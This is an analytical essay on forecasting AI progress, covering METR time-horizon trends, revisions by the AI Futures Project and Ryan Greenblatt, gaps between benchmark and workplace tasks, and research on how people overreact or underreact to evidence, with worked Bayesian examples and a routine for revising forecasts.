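A forecaster who shortens the doubling time from seven months to four but raises the requirement from a working month to a year gets a slightly later date than before. The trend's speed and shape also matter more when the required level is further away. The faster steady trend moves the date forward by less than a year if the requirement is a working month, and by more than three and a half years if it is 125 years.

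The present level matters less, unless it is measured very poorly. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7.5 hours, as Barry's corrections suggest, every date that assumes steady four-month doubling becomes less than three months later. But METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which puts a horizon of one working month 20 months away at the low end and 5 months away at the high end. The level also depends on the success rate required. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an hour, so reaching a working month at 80% reliability takes 30 months with four-month doubling, twice as long as at 50%.

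### One parameter, 22 years

The AI Futures Model has a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is harder or easier than the one before. Kwa noted for METR that this parameter can move the model's forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

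A simplified calculation reproduces most of that range. It starts from an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, sets the required horizon at 125 years, and assumes the first doubling takes 5.5 months, which was the authors' median estimate at the time.

| Each doubling compared with the one before | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 27 | May 2028 |
| 10% shorter | 47 | about the start of 2030 |
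| The same | 99 | spring 2034 |
| 10% longer | 249 | late 2046 |

After one year, the top and bottom rows differ by only half a doubling, which is about the noise on a single model's result. A year of results is therefore barely enough to detect a difference that changes the forecast by eighteen years. The real model is more complicated, because it ties the horizon to computing power and better algorithms and allows for AI speeding up its own development.

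### The titotal exchange

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, and one of the largest changes involved no new AI results. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes how corrections prompted by titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, changed the forecast. In the version of the model that extends METR's trend, with Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. One bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up research accounted for nine months of that 27-month shift.

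titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve, which becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A model with a horizon of one nanosecond would get there on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The original version also fixed the starting horizon and the 10% shortening of each doubling without allowing for any uncertainty in either.

The forecast does have the weakness raised in the objection. On that curve, halving the starting horizon delays a ten-year horizon by less than a month, so a better measurement of today's models would hardly change the forecast. The forecast depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the 10% is based on little data.

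They agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped and that one of their arguments for the curve was flawed, but they kept the curve. They now think they should have given superexponential growth more than the original 45%. Besides the argument from an infinite horizon, they argue that long tasks rely more than short ones on a shared set of planning skills, so an AI that improves at those skills should improve at many long tasks together. They also count a task as done only if the AI is as fast as a typical employee and uses no more than its share of computing power. METR sets neither condition, so the same horizon can mean different things in their forecast and in METR's measurements.

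titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched past horizons and past research speeds badly. The authors blamed the bug for most of this. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits past horizons better and the exponential one fits them worse. They call this partly luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing, and they note that the past trend is itself a single noisy series.

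The two sides agreed that many different curves fit the data, but drew different conclusions from this. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on such a weakly supported model, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to treat powerful AI as likely or unlikely to arrive during that time, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it is far away. This is a fair reason to write down a probability, but it doesn't justify trusting the one produced by a model with a 27-month error.

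### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the old model and gave later dates overall, even though its authors favoured superexponential growth more than before. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

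They gave four reasons. They had switched to METR's revised tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

Only part of this change comes from new evidence about progress. Changing the tasks altered the scores of models already released, which shortened the doubling time even without results from new models. The cut in the required horizon is a judgement about what the scores mean.

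The formula can show roughly how much each change contributed for Kokotajlo. From an 80% horizon of one hour, a steady trend needs 12.6 doublings to reach three working years. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves 19 months, and then lowering the requirement to one year saves another 6. If the requirement is lowered first, that saves 9 months and the faster doubling saves 16. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the two changes save 13 months together, and the lower requirement accounts for only 2 or 3 of them. The lower requirement therefore explains about 15% to 35% of the time saved, and faster doubling explains the rest.

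Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought was needed because Opus 4.6 impressed him, so the model affected his forecast through both its own horizon and the one he required. This is sound if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than you would expect from its horizon. If it impressed him because its horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they explain that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

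The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The choice of target affects this forecast less than it affects one based on time horizons. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than one doubling, or under four months, whereas raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings. But present uplift is harder to measure than the present horizon. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and reaching 20 from there would take 44 months.

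The August dates were only slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods agreed, and this made him more confident. However, he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

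The largest revision of the year came on 10 November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029.

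This time the forecast changed because of new data. The forecasters took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, and the median date in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

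The February date needs the most caution. Keeping only the matching futures is a valid way to apply Bayes' rule, but here it discards more than 96% of the futures under Kokotajlo's settings and relies on a part of the model that nobody had expected to matter. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later. The forecasters could not determine why their model had been wrong, and they published quickly, warning of possible errors.

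The 1.7 is also uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up puts AI's contribution between 1.24 and 2.6. The bottom of that range would have surprised few people, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, by Mowshowitz's account. The 80% is disputed too. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

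### Greenblatt's change of mind, and his change back

A forecast can also change because an expected jump didn't happen. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that much larger training runs might produce a jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

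Progress in 2025 was still faster than the historical trend, but it counted against early automation because there was no jump, and a jump was more likely if early automation was coming. Suppose that a jump by August had a 50% chance if automation was coming by 2029 and a 5% chance otherwise. The chances of no jump are then 50% and 95%, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.53 and lowers a 25% forecast to 15%. These probabilities are illustrative, but they match the size of his change. A jump would have had a Bayes factor of 10 and raised the forecast from 25% to 77%. A jump was unlikely under these numbers, so its absence could justify only a modest change.

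Greenblatt split his forecast into three stages. He expected horizons to double every 170 days, so an 80% horizon of one working month was about four years away. He then allowed perhaps two more years before AI could automate research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half before it could automate research as a whole. GPT-5's score was direct evidence only about the first stage. He disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about the first two stages. Kokotajlo expected the second stage to be shorter, and he gave a 35% chance that superexponential growth would double the pace before the one-month mark, while Greenblatt gave it 10 to 15%.

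One reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, the missing jump would be more likely even if progress were fast, and would therefore be weaker evidence against fast progress.

By March 2026, Greenblatt had returned to almost exactly his original forecast. Writing for Redwood Research, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, but he considered that weak evidence because some models will always be large steps up. Then Opus 4.6 also beat his expectations, and he expected a large increase in training computation that year.

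He had also underestimated horizons on software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. In his own trials, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two such projects, though the code was poor. Its judgement remained weak and was improving more slowly. Since most AI research is harder to check, his probability rose much less than a twentyfold longer horizon might suggest.

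### Why the same result can move people in opposite directions

Forecasters who hold a belief less firmly should move further on the same evidence, as the two forecasters in the GPT-5 example did. Forecasters with different starting probabilities can also be right to move in opposite directions. One forecaster said in an online discussion that after a middling result, someone with a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 should lower it slightly, someone at 20 to 25% should leave it unchanged, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise it.

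In an example with made-up numbers, horizons might double every seven, four or two months, and the chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 would be 2%, 20% or 80% respectively. A new model then falls close to the four-month trend, a result three times as probable under that trend as under either of the others.

| Forecaster | Prior on 7, 4 and 2 months | Automation by end of 2028, before | After |
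|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an explosion | 20%, 25%, 55% | 49% | 40% |
| Undecided | 55%, 25%, 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Expects slow progress | 80%, 15%, 5% | 9% | 11% |

All three now assign more probability to the four-month trend. The person who expected an explosion moves most of it from the faster trend, and the sceptic moves most of it from the slower one. They agree on how probable the result was under each trend, and their forecasts end up closer together.

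If a new result moves two people's forecasts further apart, they probably disagree about what the result means, for instance because only one of them thinks the benchmark tracks real work. More results from the same benchmark won't settle that disagreement.

### Benchmark tasks and workplace tasks

Naam's November 2026 article is about that last part of the forecast, the gap between benchmark and workplace. In September, OpenAI published monthly data on how often its models complete its staff's tasks, and it updated the data in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering one period, alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario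 is too high by a factor of more than 100.

A factor of 33 is five doublings. If it stays constant, it delays the forecast date but doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes has to double 9.3 times to reach a working month, which takes 37 months at four months per doubling. Starting from the benchmark estimate of about 9 hours, it would take 17 months.

Naam also says that the gap is growing, which would weaken the case for short forecasts more. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. If workplace horizons double only every eight months, a horizon of one working month is more than six years away. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and noise and changes in the mix of tasks can affect this series as much as METR's.

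Both figures behind the gap are uncertain. The benchmark figure is converted from ECI scores at about five points per doubling, not measured on METR's tasks. The workplace figure depends on how many of the tasks were possible. Suppose 10% of requests are too vague or broken for anyone to complete. A model must then succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this halves the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the horizon falls to a quarter of its original length. At 20% it disappears, because the model would have to complete every possible task. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such problems and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

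Greenblatt's estimate from March was far smaller. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. But this was an impression of 50% horizons that he gave before OpenAI published its data. Naam has better evidence for the 80% level, where vague and broken tasks do the most harm.

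Short workplace horizons don't rule out faster research either. Staff who hand over hundreds of 15-minute tasks a day may save a lot of time, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast starts from the overall pace of progress rather than the length of single tasks. But Naam's data are evidence against treating a one-month benchmark horizon as a sign that AI can take over month-long projects. Kwa similarly warns in his note that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people, and that a horizon twice as long doesn't mean twice as much automation, because the remaining failures may take longer to fix.

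Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* offers a reason for the gap. Robots learn to walk in simulation because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is harder to simulate, and a technique learned in a slightly wrong simulation fails in the real world. Much office work may also be hard to simulate because it depends on how other people respond. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's chart and the ECI.

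METR has been making its tests more realistic. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the open-ended tasks that METR added in November and was not surprised that models did badly on them. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, which isn't possible for a choice of research direction.

The trend continued on the checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours in February. Doubling every four months from there would have given 40 hours by Astra's release in September, and doubling every seven months would have given 24. A 40-hour working week fits the faster trend, but the two predictions are only 0.7 of a doubling apart,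 and METR changed its tasks between the two results. Even if the 3.6-month figure were secure, it would not refute Naam's argument, because he disputes how much those tasks resemble the actual work.

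## Avoiding overreaction and underreaction as results accumulate

Anyone who keeps a forecast about AI has to revise it several times a year as new models come out, and can err by changing it too much after each result or hardly at all. Psychologists have found both errors in experiments where they could calculate the right answer, and which error people make depends largely on the kind of evidence they see.

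### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described experiments with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. According to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university, most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at around 70%. The correct answer is about 97%.

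Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify, so people who had seen 12 chips changed their estimates about as much as they should have after one.

*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013, reprinted from 1968) concludes that people revise their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to Bayes' rule, but too little. In three experiments, *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that this shortfall stayed constant as people saw more data but shrank when each piece of data was less informative.

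*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992; reprinted 2012) offers an explanation of why people sometimes make the opposite error. It distinguishes the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. People pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is better evidence that the coin favours heads than getting four in five, even though four in five seems more convincing. Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, and it is four in the long series and three in the short one. The odds that the coin favours heads are therefore about 30 to 1 after the 60 flips and 13 to 1 after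 the five. The law of small numbers describes a similar mistake.

Massey and Wu then studied what happens when the source of the evidence can change. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. The participants knew the mix in each bin and the chance of a switch. After every draw, they estimated the probability that the computer had switched. The table gives the correct probability in three of the 12 conditions.

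| Share of each bin's main colour | Chance of a switch before each draw | After 1 blue ball | After 2 in a row | After 3 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 75% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 69% | 96% | over 99% |

Three consecutive blue balls are weak evidence of a switch in the top row and nearly conclusive in the bottom row. Massey and Wu expected people to focus on the balls and neglect the system that produced them, and so to react too similarly in all conditions. This would make people overreact more when the evidence is noisy and change is rare, and underreact more when the evidence is clear and change is common.

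The first experiment supports this only partly. People changed their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the clearest and most changeable condition, a blue ball should have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by 12. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they raised it by 2 points when they should have raised it by 6. When the evidence was clear, the shortfall was larger in percentage points, but not as a share of the correct change.

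Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, Massey and Wu chose the sequences so that the correct answer was nearly the same in every condition, and 29 of 32 students mostly erred in the predicted pattern. In the other, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once a draw from the blue bin became more likely than not. On average, they first predicted blue when that chance was 11% in the noisiest and most stable condition, and 90% in the clearest and most changeable one.

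Conservatism predicts that people will change a forecast too little after a single noisy AI score. But this bias is weakest when evidence is uninformative, and one model's score is little more informative than one poker chip. GPT-5's result had a Bayes factor of about two or three in most of the earlier calculations, and a red chip has a factor of 2.3. Griffin and Tversky's account predicts too large a change after a spectacular score that depends on a few long tasks, such as Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and too small a change after a long run of unremarkable scores that all lean the same way.

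Applying Massey and Wu's account requires an estimate of how often AI trends change. People have argued for roughly two changes of speed since 2019, over a few dozen frontier models, so 5% per model is a reasonable guess. At that rate, and with evidence as noisy as METR's, forecasters are closer to the top of the table than the bottom, so they are relatively prone to see a new trend too soon. This risk is greatest for the newest models, because their scores are the noisiest. If training methods now change so fast that a new trend begins every year, forecasters are more likely to recognize a new trend too late.

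Whether people overreact or underreact may also depend on the question they are answering. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports experiments in which participants saw the same signals but underreacted when judging a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. Someone forecasting AI progress could make both errors at once by doubting that the trend has changed while expecting another very large improvement from the next model.

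A forecaster who writes down both her probability for each trend and her prediction can see whether they conflict. Suppose she gives a 56% chance to a four-month doubling time and 44% to a seven-month one. Over the next 164 days, the faster trend would produce 1.35 doublings and the slower one 0.77, so she should expect about 1.1 on average. If she predicts 1.35, she is forecasting as though she were certain of the faster trend.

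### Why small steps go with accuracy

Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate the right forecast, but researchers can check which forecasting habits are associated with accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) did this for 515 forecasters and 481 questions in a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

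The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Atanasov and colleagues split forecasters at the median for how often they forecast (1.6 forecasts per question) and at the median for how large their changes were (19 percentage points). They used one set of questions to classify forecasters and another to score them.

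| Forecaster's habit | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.43 |

The frequency and size of updates were related to accuracy for different reasons. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but they improved as a question went on, probably because these people followed the news. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct.

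Copying the small changes without the good starting forecast would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger changes. Shrinking the changes by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% worse. Enlarging the changes by 20 to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% better, and about two thirds of forecasters would have gained from larger changes.

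The tournament also gave an hour of training to about half the forecasters, randomly chosen. Their changes were 12% smaller on average, and their forecasts were more accurate. The training taught people to start from base rates and combine several sources, which may have made large corrections less necessary. Scientific American notes that the training materials didn't explicitly recommend small steps.

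Political news often arrives gradually, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that the advantage of small updates may not hold where information comes in a few large pieces, as in drug trials. AI releases are somewhere in between. A forecaster who gets only a few useful results a year should sometimes make a large update, using the weight formula to set its size even if the change doesn't look cautious.

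### A budget for changing your mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test for excessive swings that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. The forecaster squares each change in her probability and adds up the squares, including the final jump to 0% or 100% when the question resolves. If she starts at probability p and updates by Bayes' rule, the expected total is:

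expected total squared movement = p × (1 − p)

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, so the squared changes total 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the squared changes total 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average total is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

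If p is a forecaster's probability, p × (1 − p) measures her uncertainty. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster changes her probability because she has learned something, so on average the sum of her squared changes must equal the fall in her uncertainty. If her probability keeps swinging but she remains just as unsure, she is probably reacting to noise.

If a forecaster starts at 30%, the squared changes in her forecast have an expected total of 0.21 by the time the question resolves. If she makes ten moves back and forth between 30% and 60%, each adds 0.3², or 0.09. Those moves total 0.9, more than four times the expected total, before counting the final change when the question resolves.

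This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove irrational updating. The formula gives an average, and a rational forecaster can exceed it when the news happens to alternate. Because squared movement is never negative, a total of 0.9 or more can happen at most 23% of the time if the average is 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter bound, under which a single question starting at 30% would need a total of about 2.5, or about 28 such swings, to rule out rational updating at the 95% level.

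A forecaster's updates on a single question can't show that she moved too little. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that AI will not automate coding by 2030, and would expect clear signs well before automation happened. Her probability may rise slightly each month without those signs until it reaches 100%. The squares of hundreds of tiny changes add up to almost zero, even though every change may have been right.

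Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This may be compatible with the finding that most tournament forecasters should have made larger changes, because the movement test counts every change along the way, while the recalculation by Atanasov and colleagues scored only the last forecast on each question. Someone who gives too little weight to older evidence will make large changes after each piece of news and still end up less certain than all the evidence justifies.

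The test works for probabilities but not for expected dates. Dates have no fixed scale, so any sequence of expected dates could be rational under some set of beliefs. A forecaster who moves her expected date for automated coding from 2029 to 2032 and back may be overreacting, but she can't tell from the dates alone. To apply the test, she would have to track her probability that coding will be automated by a fixed date.

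Greenblatt's probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15% in 2025, then rose to about 26% in March 2026. The squares of these two changes add up to 0.022, whereas a rational forecaster starting at 25% would expect a total of 0.19 by the time the question resolves. His changes amount to only about an eighth of that total, even though returning to roughly the original number may look like indecision.

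### A panel that expected the old pace

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 that asked for the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

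On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast was 1.18 doublings by the end of December, and this one result accounted for 1.05 of them.

The pace they forecast explains much of the surprise. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days means doubling every 216 days, or about seven months, which is close to METR's original long-run trend. If the record had doubled every four months, it would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year. With METR's 89-day doubling time, it would have reached about 11 hours. The median expert seems to have given little weight to the evidence that progress had sped up since 2024.

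The missed forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise in comparing two horizons is around 0.7 doublings. Forecasting the record also differs from forecasting the trend, since the record-setting model has often benefited from luck on the test. When many experts miss the same forecast, their errors are not independent, because they had read the same charts.

A second question in the survey makes underreaction more plausible. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030 or earlier. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.23 doublings. Even if models reached eight hours at the start of 2030, each doubling would take about 29 months, four times as long as the panel's median implied for 2026. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months per doubling. The medians from the two questions may not match any one person's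 view, and some experts may expect a sharp slowdown. But a panel that expected the old trend to continue would have said 2028 at the latest.

The experts' broader views have changed slowly too. Their average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. That small change may be right, since benchmark results are weak evidence of how society will use AI in 2040.

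Forecasters with shorter timelines had erred the other way a year earlier. Both Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that errors about 2025 also depended on the measure. Scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public attention to AI grew more slowly than forecast. Two of the forecasters had expected faster progress on RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks than occurred. A person can therefore expect too little progress on one question and too much on another, and deciding to be bolder or more cautious in general would fix only one of the errors.

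### Acting before the trend is clear

A forecaster can be right to doubt a new trend and still have good reason to prepare for it. Massey and Wu give two business cases. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to X-ray manufacturing and shifted significant resources to the method, but the industry didn't switch. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. It lost its leading position as a result, and the decision contributed to its later bankruptcy. Both mistakes look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, but they show that acting early and waiting can each be expensive.

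How much evidence to require before acting depends on the costs of acting and of waiting. Suppose a hospital is considering whether to rebuild its computer network in case AI makes hacking much easier. The figures are made up. If AI progress is fast and the network isn't ready, the hospital will lose $1 million. A rebuild costs $400,000 and takes a year. The hospital expects to know in six months whether progress is fast, but a rebuild that starts then will finish too late. For $30,000, it can map its systems and reserve a contractor now, which would let it start the rebuild in six months and still finish in time.

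| Chance that progress is fast | Wait | Rebuild now | Prepare now, decide in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30,000 | $400,000 | $42,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $70,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| 56% | $560,000 | $400,000 | $254,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $400,000 | $410,000 |

The expected cost of waiting is the chance of fast progress times $1 million. Preparing costs $30,000 plus that chance times the $400,000 cost of rebuilding. Preparing is cheaper than either waiting or rebuilding immediately when the chance is between 5% and about 92%. The hospital should therefore prepare at both 30% and 56%, the probabilities before and after GPT-5 in the earlier example, and it doesn't need to settle whether GPT-5's result justified 46% or 56%.

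The example favors preparation because it assumes that six months of evidence will show whether the trend is fast. If that evidence instead misses a fast trend 20% of the time, and falsely signals one 10% of the time when progress is slow, the expected cost of preparing at a 30% probability of a fast trend rises from $150,000 to $214,000. That is still the lowest of the three options, but preparing now beats waiting only when the probability is above about 13%. The hospital also can't make every cheap preparation someone proposes, because 20 of them at $30,000 each would cost more than the rebuild.

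Sometimes a warning is reliable but comes too late to use. *Turning back from the brink* models a fishery to examine whether the warning signs of a collapse come early enough for managers to prevent it. Someone planning for faster AI progress should compare how long the evidence will take to arrive with how long the response will take. Waiting six months for another AI model is sensible if the response takes a week, but not if it takes two years.

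Keeping belief and action separate also helps prevent bias in the forecast. Someone who wants the hospital to prepare may be tempted to claim a 60% chance of fast progress, although 15% would be enough to justify the $30,000. Someone who dreads the cost of a rebuild may dismiss good evidence. Both can report their real probabilities if they argue about the costs openly.

### A routine for revising forecasts

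*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), an earlier study of the forecasting tournament, found that the best forecasters treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice. For AI results, that practice could take the following form:

1. **Record the forecast.** Write down a question with a fixed date and a named source that will settle it, and give a probability. Record a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for the next important score, so that the forecast has a spread as well as a centre.
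2. **Decide in advance what would change it.** Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a four-month doubling time over a seven-month one, and expects a comparable model in six months. If each model's score has a spread of 0.64 doublings, no gain should lower her probability to about 15%, a gain of one doubling should lower it to 27%, and a gain of two should raise it to 45%. The middle case is easy to misread, because a doubling in six months sounds fast but is slightly closer to what the slower trend predicts.
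3. **Review on a schedule.** Once a quarter is often enough for most purposes. Consider all the models released since the last review together, because their errors overlap, and list in advance any event that would justify an extra review.
4. **Give a reason for staying put as well as for moving.** In the tournament, people who often re-entered their previous forecast unchanged were slightly less accurate.
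5. **Score the forecasts.** When questions resolve, calculate the Brier scores and check whether the misses mostly lie in one direction. Add up the squared changes too, but only across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest waiting until total movement reaches at least 3, which would take about 15 resolved questions that each started at 30%.

Questions about automated research may take years to resolve, which is too slow for practice. Forecasts of the next model's score or of a company's revenue at the end of the quarter resolve sooner, so a forecaster can use them to learn within a year or two whether she tends to overreact or underreact.
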